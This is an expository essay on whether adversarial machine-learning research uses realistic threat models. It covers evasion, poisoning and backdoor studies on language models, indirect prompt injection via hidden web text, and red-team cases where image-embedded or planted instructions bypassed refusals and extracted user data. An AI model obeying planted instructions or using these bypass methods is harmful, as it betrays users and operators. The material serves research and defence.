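# Publication Incentives and Realism Standards in Adversarial Machine Learning Research

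## Threat models and what attackers are assumed to know

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how an attacker can make a machine-learning model err, leak data or misbehave, and how to prevent it. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Training runs the model on many inputs with known answers and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match those answers. Spam filters, face-recognition gates and chatbots all contain such models, and someone can gain when one of them makes a mistake.

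Researchers have repeatedly shown that models are easy to fool, but whether the attackers in their papers resemble anyone who attacks real products is disputed. Critics say that in many papers the attacker has a copy of the model, thousands of free attempts or a goal that few criminals share, and that peer review rewards this. Defenders answer that security work has to assume the strongest attacker, or that simplified problems are good science. The dispute is about threat models, which are statements of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and how they go about it.

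### The four parts of a threat model

A criminal might build a phishing page, a copy of a bank's login page that collects the passwords people type into it. To stop such pages, a security company might run a detector that scores web pages and blocks the ones that look like phishing. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) describes a commercial detector of this kind, made up of several image classifiers that check different things, such as logos and login forms.

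The phisher wants the page to pass as harmless. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) sort attackers' goals by the kind of damage they cause. An attack on integrity produces a wrong answer where the attacker wants one while everything else works as usual. An attack on availability makes the system useless to its legitimate users, and an attack on privacy extracts information about the model, its data or its users. The phisher attacks integrity, since a detector that stopped working altogether would alert the company.

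An attacker's knowledge can include the training data, the features (the measurements the model works from), the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Researchers call an attacker who knows all of this white-box and one who sees at most the model's outputs black-box, though they use both labels loosely. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker always knows something, because anyone who knows what a classifier is for can guess a good deal about it. For example, the phisher can guess that the detector compares logos.

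An attacker's capabilities are what they can change and how often they can try. The phisher controls every element of their own page but usually none of the company's training data. The page must still look like the bank's, or customers won't type their passwords into it. The query budget, which is the number of times an attacker can submit inputs and see the results, is small here. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, an attacker who wants the detector's verdict has to subscribe to the company's product, fetch the page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist.

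Strategy is the procedure that turns the other three into an attack. Biggio and Roli write it as an optimisation problem, which for a single input $x$ comes to

$$x^* \in \arg\max_{x' \in \Phi(x)} A(x', \theta).$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the set of altered versions that the attacker's capabilities allow, $\theta$ is what the attacker knows, and $A$ measures how well a version serves the attacker's goal. A phisher who tries a few layouts and keeps the one that lasts longest is solving the same problem by hand.

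A threat model is realistic if the goal, access, time and money it assumes fit someone who could plausibly attack a deployed system. Time and money are easy to overlook because they are not among the four parts of a threat model. But an attacker who wants to make a profit will not spend a month on something that another method achieves in an afternoon.

### The attacks that researchers study

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) sets out the six most studied attacks and the access each one needs.

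Poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The attacker must be able to insert or change training records, or at least change their labels. A phisher who could get enough phishing pages into the company's training set with the label "harmless" would make the detector worse for everyone. A backdoor uses the same access more selectively. The attacker's records train the model to respond to a trigger, such as a particular phrase or image patch, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. This requires some control over the training data and, later, over an input that carries the trigger.

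Whether a poisoning attack is plausible can depend on how much training data the attacker must control. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents, which were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest of these models, that share would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tested, but 100 were not.

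Evasion means causing a deployed model to misjudge an input, as the phisher is trying to do. The attacker must control the input and have the model's parameters, a view of its outputs, or another model to practise on. The input is called an adversarial example. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term broadly, for any input that an attacker designed to make a model err, however large or obvious the change.

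The other three attacks extract information. In model stealing, the attacker submits inputs, records the outputs and trains a copy on the pairs. Membership inference determines whether a given record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. The attacker usually needs the record and access to the model's outputs. Attribute inference recovers a sensitive feature of the training data, and Grosse and colleagues list it as requiring the model's parameters. Some authors call this property inference. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use "attribute inference" for individual training records and "property inference" for the training set as a whole.

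Language models have added a seventh, indirect prompt injection, which Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Not what you've signed up for*. The attacker plants instructions in content that a language model will read, such as a web page, an email or a code repository, to divert it from its user's task. In one test, text on a web page that was invisible to humans changed the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user opened the page with the chatbot in the browser's sidebar. The attacker needs no access to the model and hardly any technical skill, only a place to put text where the model will retrieve it.

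### The bounded-perturbation problem

Much of the literature on evasion studies one precisely defined task. The attacker receives an image that the model classifies correctly and may change it only a little. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

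The image is $x$, its correct label is $y$, and $\theta$ now stands for the model's parameters. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer moves away from the correct one. The attacker adds a change $\delta$, and the condition on the right limits each entry of $\delta$ to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. This is a bounded perturbation, a change kept within a fixed mathematical size as a stand-in for "hard to notice".

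A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. With $\varepsilon$ set to 8, a common choice, an attacker can change each value by up to 8, so 100 may become anything from 92 to 108. Most people would not see a change this small, which is about 3% of the full range. Yet it leaves 17 options for nearly every value, so the number of permitted images has around 185,000 digits. The bound has to be small because if every value could move by more than half the range, as Mądry and colleagues note, the attacker could turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could be expected to label correctly.

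Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why such slight changes matter. Suppose a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who raises every value with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$, and lowers every value with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$, shifts the total by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values. If pixels run from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, every weight has size 0.01 and there are about 150,000 values, the total shifts by about 47. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift it by about 0.12, because the individual changes mostly cancel out. The attack therefore depends on coordinating changes across many values, which requires the attacker to know or estimate which way to change each one.

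### Gradients and the access they require

That information is the gradient. For the photograph it is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each value, and each entry is what the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls a local rate of change: how fast the output changes as one input value changes and the others stay fixed. Where the loss has a positive slope the attacker brightens the value, and where it has a negative slope the attacker darkens it. Goodfellow and colleagues do this in a single step, which they call the fast gradient sign method:

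$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the one-step attack was designed for speed, not to find the smallest change that works. A stronger attack takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each and moving any value that exceeds the bound back within it. Mądry and colleagues measured the difference on a network they had trained to resist such attacks, using small colour images and a bound of 8 levels. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% after the one-step attack and 45.8% after twenty steps.

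Software computes a gradient by working backwards through the network from the loss to the input, using the weights at every layer. Someone who has only the outputs cannot run this calculation. One way to estimate the gradient instead is to change an input value slightly, see how the model's confidence score changes, and repeat. Doing this for every value in the photograph takes more than 150,000 queries for a single gradient. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query-based attacks typically need fewer than 1,000, and some use only the final label.

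The other way is to train a substitute model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) start with a very small set of inputs, such as ten images of each handwritten digit, and ask the target model to label them. They train the substitute on those labels, create new inputs by shifting the old ones in directions where the substitute's output varies, have the target label these, and train again. Since they know all the substitute's parameters, they can compute its gradients and use them to craft adversarial examples. Many of these also fool the target, which researchers call transfer. A model hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. Papernot and colleagues had created the target models under their own accounts, so the experiment showed what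 is possible with label access alone but did not attack anyone's working product.

The phisher is in a worse position. The detector gives only one slow verdict per page, so querying it hundreds of times is hardly practical. The phisher could still train a substitute model on phishing pages gathered elsewhere and hope that attacks on it transfer to the detector, if that seemed worth the effort.

### Models and ML systems

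In most of these experiments, the target is a model on its own, but companies deploy ML systems, which combine models with filters, rules and human reviewers. In the phishing detector, for example, a page with an uncertain combined score goes to a human analyst. A change that only lowers the model's confidence may therefore trigger the human review that the phisher wants to avoid.

Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company Meta, describe Facebook's four-layer defence against spam. The outermost layer looks for automated behaviour, the second checks whether an account obtained its access legitimately, and the third looks for activity unlike that of ordinary users. Classifiers judge the content of a post only in the last layer, and research papers usually attack these classifiers. Repeated queries over a short time tend to trigger the outermost layer. A blocked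 spammer typically cannot tell which layer was responsible, and the same post may lead to a ban one time and a delay another.

Apruzzese and colleagues call systems like these "invisible", meaning that ordinary users may not know that a decision was made, or when or why. They contrast them with open systems, whose code is public, and closed systems, whose users can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot look inside. The phishing detector is both closed and invisible to the phisher.

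Extra components don't make a system safe, because attackers can target them too. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack on the step that resizes images before they reach an object-recognition model. The attacker prepares a picture that becomes a different picture when the software shrinks it. The model labels the shrunken picture correctly, but that label is wrong for the original.

### From spam filters to agents

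Adversarial machine learning is older than the deep neural networks that made it famous. Vassilev and colleagues trace its theoretical roots to 1988, but Biggio and Roli date the first real work to 2004, when two groups studied how spammers could evade filters that added up a weight for each word. A spammer could misspell words typical of spam and add words typical of legitimate mail, starting with those that had the largest weights. The weights of such a filter are its gradient, so these were simple gradient attacks. Poisoning attacks followed in 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms.

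For a while, some researchers hoped that more complicated models would be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a detector of malicious PDF files had succeeded on only 0.025% of them, and they credited the detector's nonlinear design. Battista Biggio and colleagues then easily evaded nonlinear models, including neural networks, by following their gradients. Šrndić and Laskov, whose first attack had suited linear models, later used the same gradient method successfully against PDF detectors like their own. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it is meant to defeat, and researchers have had to relearn the importance of such attacks several times.

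Also in 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness while studying what image networks learn. Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that imperceptible changes to a picture could alter a network's answer at will, and that the same altered pictures often fooled other networks. It coined the term "adversarial examples". Interest grew rapidly, and small changes to images were the field's standard problem for most of the following decade. The problem is still open, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent theoretical contribution.

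Attention has since moved to language models and to agents, which are language models with tools for browsing the web or running commands. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that attacks on image classifiers had a clear bound and a clear measure of success, whereas an attack on a language model may use any text. Researchers also have to judge whether the reply is harmful, often by using another language model. Gradients are less useful because text can only change by whole words or fragments. People still find stronger attacks by hand than automated methods do.

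Machine-learning researchers send this work to conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, while security researchers favour the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, USENIX Security, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Apruzzese and colleagues counted 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, at those four security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Far more appear on arXiv, a public server where researchers can post papers before peer review. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 there from 2021 to July 2024, or roughly nine a day.

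## The case that papers study unrealistic attackers

Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside the field. Gilmer and colleagues mostly worked at Google Brain, and one of them, Ian Goodfellow, had helped devise the fast gradient sign method. They examined papers that defend models against small changes to inputs and justify the work as security. More than fifty of these papers used nearly the same rules for the bounded-perturbation problem and had the attacker start from a random input from the data. Gilmer and colleagues questioned whether anyone attacking a real product would have to follow such rules. They exempted some earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion from this criticism.

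### What the attacker can submit

An attacker's action space is the set of inputs they can use. Gilmer and colleagues describe five action spaces, listed here from most to least restrictive.

| Action space | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes that no person could detect | None that they found compelling |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A pirated sports broadcast |
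| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems real to a person | A hidden command to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

In the broadcast example, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid, and a platform uses a model to compare streams with the original footage. The pirate has to keep the fight watchable, but the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate cropped edges or a recording of a television screen. Pirates already use both tricks, but the standard rules exclude them by limiting how much an attacker can change a picture. Even shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, which few people would notice, usually changes it by far more than the limit allows.

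The voice-assistant example is harder to classify. An attacker hides a command in a voicemail or a television advertisement so that a device in someone's home buys something or unlocks a security system. The recording has to sound innocent only if someone is listening and the device does not confirm the command aloud. Any noise will do if nobody is home, and a listener who hears the device announce a purchase will become suspicious anyway. So the right threat model depends on details of the product that a paper about the speech model alone would leave out. Even when the recording must sound innocent, the attacker can compose it from scratch rather than start from somebody else's.

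### Starting inputs and the order of moves

A spammer can start from whatever text works best, whereas an attacker under the standard rules must start from a random input. The attacker can submit that input unchanged and hope that the model gets it wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks got about one in eight unaltered images wrong, so someone who could keep submitting random images would soon find a mistake. Many defences make this easier by raising the error rate on unaltered inputs.

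In a separate passage, Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. The fast gradient sign method can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images, but an undefended model misclassifies most of them, so an attacker can rely on the method. He also thought it unrealistic to assume that an attacker is either always or never present.

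The order of moves also matters. If the attacker must choose a method before seeing the defender's model, the inputs follow a pattern that the defender can learn by collecting examples and training on them. If the defender moves first, the attacker can tailor inputs to the finished model, which leaves no fixed pattern to learn. Several papers proposed ways to detect adversarial examples without making clear who moved first, and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then broke many of these detectors by moving second. In spam filtering, attackers and defenders keep taking turns.

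*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) models attack and defense as a formal game. In white-box and query-based attacks, the defender commits to a model and the attacker responds. In transfer attacks, which the attacker prepares on a substitute model, each side chooses without seeing the other's move. The paper calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems because companies guard their models' parameters closely.

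### Small perturbations in search of a scenario

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an undetectable change, and found no compelling case. A subtle change often helps, since the attack may work for longer before anyone notices it, but if it fails, the attacker can make a bigger change.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" questions the scenarios that other papers offer as motivation. In a common one, someone slightly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Anyone who wants to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind sometimes blows signs over. In another scenario, a traffic camera misreads an altered number plate. People can review the photographs,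 so a driver would do better with fake mud or a spray that causes glare, which might also defeat the human reviewers.

Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the best available defence for images of handwritten digits, which Mądry and colleagues had designed and nobody had broken under the standard rules. The defence failed every time when they changed only background pixels and left the digit legible. An attacker with no knowledge of the model could also cause an error by drawing a line across the image at a random angle, after a median of six queries. The experiment shows that a defence can succeed under the standard rules and fail against someone who only has to keep the content recognisable. It does not reveal a real threat, because criminals have little to gain from misread test digits.

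They concluded that papers on such defences had mostly considered "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". They urged researchers either to describe a realistic attacker, with at least one real system as motivation, or to present the work as machine-learning research and drop the security claim.

### What an attack costs

Apruzzese and colleagues add an economic argument. Attackers act when they expect the benefits to exceed the costs, and crude methods often work. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, write the attacker's net benefit as

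$$u(x^*) = g(x^*) - c(x, x^*),$$

where $g$ is what the attacker gains if the altered input $x^*$ succeeds and $c$ is the cost of turning the original input $x$ into it.

Kireev and colleagues give the example of a bank's fraud detector that looks at the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. A fraudster who raises the amount from 200 to 2,000 dollars without setting off the alarm may gain far more, and it doesn't matter that a person would easily notice the change. Early work on adversarial machine learning modelled attackers by their costs, but after 2013 researchers largely replaced costs with bounds on the size of the change. Defenders rarely know an attacker's exact costs, but Kireev and colleagues point out that a lower estimate is enough, because a defence that holds against an attacker with those costs also holds against anyone whose costs are higher.

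As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the phisher from the previous section puts up 100 pages and earns 50 dollars from each one that passes the detector. Blurring the bank's logo takes an hour of work, worth 20 dollars. A gradient-based attack takes ten days of skilled work at 400 dollars a day, because someone has to collect pages, train a substitute model and turn the pixel changes back into a working web page.

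| Method | Pages that pass | Income (dollars) | Cost (dollars) | Profit (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 20 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Blurred logo | 50 | 2,500 | 20 | 2,480 |
| Gradient-based attack | 80 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0 |

The gradient-based attack passes the detector most often but earns nothing. That could change with more pages. The attack brings in an average of 15 dollars more per page than blurring, so the attacker would recover its extra cost of 3,980 dollars after about 265 pages. The economic argument therefore depends on the actual costs and on how long the method keeps working.

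Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, addressed both points in a 2022 Twitter discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reprint. He wrote that "the optimization for an adversarial ex. is not the expensive part". In his view, the money goes into engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious marks for a defender to recognise. He bet that if someone used most published attacks at scale, Sophos would block them within a few hours and force the attacker to rewrite the tool. A phisher who had to spend the 4,000 dollars again after every 100 pages would never make a profit, whereas blurring logos in a new way costs little.

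Berlin was betting on his own company's product, not reporting a measurement. Battista Biggio, who took part in the same discussion, replied that his research was meant to show that some model designs were much less secure than others, and had never aimed to get past a complete antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two sides were talking about different attackers, since companies worry most about attacks at scale while many papers assume a subtle attacker.

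Researchers often measure an attacker's effort by the number of queries, but this can be misleading. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners used the fewest queries, but they were a team of two and finished on the last of the competition's 42 days. The person who used 608 queries worked alone and finished on day 12. The team with 9,982 queries had automated its attack and probably spent little human effort. The records show when teams submitted pages but not how many hours they worked, so nobody can calculate how much effort each attack really took. Still, a criminal who can query freely but has to pay for labour might well prefer the automated attack, even though it came fourth.

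### Attacking a whole product

The critics also object that papers attack a model on its own, while real attackers face the whole product. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*. Most of them worked at Microsoft, and they had the unusual advantage of full access to deployed ML systems with millions of users.

Researchers who attacked these systems found that the weakness often lay in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, if one model fails to stop an invalid input, the next model has to process something unlike anything in its training data, and its strange behaviour can reveal how the system works. Making each model more accurate or more robust to small perturbations does not repair this kind of flaw.

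Products also make attacks harder. Evtimov and colleagues apply the work factor, an older concept from computer security that compares the effort an attack requires with the attacker's resources. An attacker who sends pictures to an online service can replace every pixel, but one facing a camera has to project an image or make a physical object, which may require expensive equipment or detailed knowledge of the model. On video, such objects fooled the model in only some frames. Attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew all the software and the model's parameters. A system that stops responding after several suspicious inputs could therefore prevent many attacks.

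Evtimov and colleagues concluded that the adversarial examples that researchers most often study are "not a significant concern for real-world deployments". They did not name the products or report how often they found each kind of flaw, so outsiders cannot check how typical their experience was.

Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, later reached a similar view. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based methods and sometimes better. One model usually refused text requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the testers placed the instructions on an image. In another test, manually written prompts in a language with little training data revealed the names of a product's internal functions. The testers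 then used planted instructions to generate a script that ran those functions and extracted private user data. Because the team was imitating attackers, its results are better evidence of which methods work than of which ones criminals choose.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to systems that detect intrusions into computer networks. Outsiders cannot see these models' gradients, and companies do not design the systems to answer outsiders' queries. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot adjust each one freely the way they could adjust pixels in an image.

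### Attackers who do not exist yet

The main objection to these arguments is that they are based on a standard of realism set by today's attackers, while defences also have to work against future ones. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that nobody can rule out powerful future adversaries targeting the models inside real products. Which attack is more profitable could also change quickly. In the invented example above, the gradient-based attack would be more profitable than blurring even for 100 pages if it cost less than 1,520 dollars.

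Skilled work of this kind is getting cheaper. The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can autonomously break published defences against adversarial examples. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised white-box attack algorithms against language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues calculate an attack's value as profit per victim times number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. They argue that language models will make many attacks worthwhile that were too expensive with human labour.

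An attacker does not necessarily need gradients either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could use fuzzing instead, which here means trying random changes and keeping the best. This is a cruder form of the same search. Evidence that criminals do not compute gradients is therefore weak evidence that they could not find the same weaknesses.

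Gilmer and colleagues accept that research should consider hypothetical threats, but they want researchers to favour situations with some basis in the real world and to give at least one convincing example of each threat they study. Lower costs do not provide such an example for undetectable changes, because people watching a pirated boxing match will tolerate cropping however cheap computation becomes. Cheaper skilled work also makes simple attacks cheaper. Without needing any adversarial examples, Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords and for secrets that a criminal could use for blackmail. At a cost of roughly 60 to 100 dollars, a model found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool that cost 1.50 dollars, and made fewer false identifications.

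The critics therefore have a stronger case against requiring undetectable changes than against assuming powerful attackers in general. An attacker's access, skill and money can change within a few years, and a company may use the same product for longer.

The critics do not reject worst-case research. Apruzzese and colleagues say researchers may appropriately assume that attackers have perfect knowledge, and they consider each of the 88 papers they reviewed correct on its own. They ask researchers to count costs as well, because companies have limited budgets and will deal with common threats first. They add that even nation-states do not have unlimited resources. Evtimov and colleagues likewise advise companies to plan for attackers who know their defences and adapt to them.

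A reviewer of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper thought it reasonable to study defences against attackers who can only submit queries, but unreasonable to rely on a defence that works only because the attacker does not know what the defender is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues called this a legitimate point and agreed that defences against attackers with perfect knowledge would be better. But they thought it unfair to reject a paper merely because its attacker lacks perfect knowledge, if such an attacker is likely to exist.

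## The case for assuming the strongest attacker

The reviewer who objected to defences that depend on an attacker's ignorance was applying a rule that the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. Armies had begun to send orders by telegraph and needed ciphers that many people could use in the field, where the enemy might capture a codebook. Kerckhoffs required a cipher to stay secure even if the enemy obtained everything except the key. Officers could memorise a key and change it after a loss, whereas replacing a captured system would take far longer. Cryptographers call this rule Kerckhoffs's principle, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later shortened it to "the enemy knows the system".

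Relying on a secret design instead is called "security by obscurity". According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), the principle means that obscurity should not be the main protection. A company may still keep details private as one measure among many.

### From ciphers to models

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide that includes a checklist for testing defences, applies the principle to machine learning. It advises researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, even if the attacker cannot see the model's parameters. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by submitting queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input would qualify, but a single random vector added to every output would not, because an attacker who knows the unmodified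 output can subtract it to recover the vector.

A model's parameters make a poor key by these standards. Replacing them means training a new model, and adversarial examples designed for the old one may well transfer to it. Queries to the model can also leak its parameters, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) treats recovering them as a code-breaking problem. Some researchers have tried to give models a proper key. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a design in which the attacker may know the architecture and the training data and see every output, but does not know the contents of one secret component.

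### Why evaluators assume the worst

Defenders may face an attacker more capable than any they have met, and ordinary testing gives little indication of what such an attacker could do. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the flaw, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly. They call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works.

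A model meant to be secret can also leak. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) describes two common ways this happens: an insider may pass the model on, or someone may reverse-engineer the software of a device that contains it. A defence that depends on secrecy can therefore fail everywhere at once, even if attacks have not improved.

Testing against the strongest attacker also covers the weaker ones. Let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{query}}$ be the attacks available to someone who can only submit inputs, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{full}}$ those available to someone who can do the same and also knows the model and its defence. Every attack in the first set is in the second, so

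$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{full}}} \text{accuracy}(a) \;\le\; \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{query}}} \text{accuracy}(a).$$

If a model still classifies 60% of images correctly under the best fully informed attack, it will do at least as well against anyone who knows less. Good accuracy against a less informed attacker doesn't show that the model would withstand a fully informed one. The guarantee covers only attackers who can make only the same kinds of changes to the image, so a defence against small pixel changes may not work against someone who crops the picture.

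Limited knowledge of a model may not hold attackers back much. In *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) compared published attacks on undefended photo classifiers. The best attack without access to the model, which used its training data and training method, caused errors on 93% of images on average. Attacks that used the model's parameters reached 96% to 100%. However, two other attacks with the same limited information reached only 72% and 80%, and the classifiers misclassified about 25% of images even when they were unaltered. None of the attacks without model access had been tried on defended models, where knowledge may matter more.

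The remaining premise is that weak tests make bad defences look good. Nobody can compute the minimum in the inequality above for a large model, so evaluators run a few attacks and report the lowest accuracy they find. That figure may be far too high if the attacks were poor.

### Hidden gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine papers accepted that year by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All nine claimed, without a mathematical proof, that their defences resisted attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence is designed in a way that denies an attacker a useful gradient.

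Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the model sees it. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96. A tiny change to the input has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. An evaluator who runs the fast gradient sign method will find that the image does not change and may conclude that the model is robust. Yet an attacker who may change each value by up to 8 can raise 100 to 105, which the defence rounds to 112. The model then receives a change of 16, twice the permitted size. The defence blocks one method of finding harmful images but does not remove them.

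Athalye and colleagues attacked such defences by running the model forwards as usual, rounding included, and then leaving the rounding step out when they computed the gradient backwards. If $g$ is the rounding step and $f$ the model behind it, the approximation is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{\,z = g(x)}.$$

This works because $g(x)$ stays close to $x$. The rounded value moves in jumps, but over larger distances it rises about as fast as the original. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps.

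Other defences used randomness to obscure the gradient. One resized each image by a random amount and added a border of random width, so a gradient computed for one version was misleading for the next. Its designers dismissed an attack using many more random versions as "computationally impossible", and reported 32.8% accuracy under their own strongest attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random versions and reduced accuracy to zero. Another group of defences passed the image through a long repeated calculation, in which the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control.

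Athalye and colleagues completely circumvented six of the seven defences and partially circumvented the other, while obeying the limits that each paper had set for its attacker. They could not refute the claims of the remaining two papers. Both used adversarial training, in which a model trains on adversarial examples until it learns to classify them. One of these methods, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on small colour images under attack.

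The thermometer encoding defence shows how an evaluator could have noticed the problem. It converts each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to keep 80% accuracy under an attack with full knowledge of the model. But adversarial examples made on a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the fully informed attack must have been weak. Athalye and colleagues' stronger attack reduced the accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved alone, because the model had been trained against a weak attack.

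Other signs of the same fault are that a one-step attack beats one that takes many steps, that random guessing finds errors a gradient attack misses, and that an attacker who may change the image without limit sometimes fails.

### Adaptive attacks after 2018

In response, researchers began testing their defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them. Most added no robustness. They did not select the defences by whether the attacks succeeded, but they did choose them to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate for the whole literature.

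Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and each of their attacks was simpler than the adaptive attack in the paper that proposed the defence. Many researchers had tested their own defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without redesigning the attack, so their tests were not truly adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, and added that some of the defensive ideas might still have merit if stronger tests supported them.

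Defences that hid gradients had not disappeared either. Carlini complained that some later papers argued at length that their defences did more than make the attacker's optimisation fail, but that in every case the defences did only that.

The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports bypassing 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, with success rates above 90% for most, although the original papers for the majority of these defences had reported rates near zero.

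This history strongly supports the premise about weak tests. The re-evaluations showed that the papers' claims were false by the papers' own standards. They did not examine who attacks real products, so the history provides less support for the claim that defenders should plan for fully informed attackers.

### How far the comparison with ciphers holds

Cryptographers can assume a very strong attacker because their best ciphers survive one. Carlini (2021) asked in a talk whether machine learning was where cryptography had been in the 1990s, and answered "Maybe not", partly because the two fields have different standards of success. Cryptographers expect an attack on a good cipher to succeed with a probability of $2^{-128}$, about 3 in $10^{39}$, and call the cipher broken if someone raises that to $2^{-127}$. In machine learning, the best defence in the 2018 re-evaluation failed on 53% of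 images.

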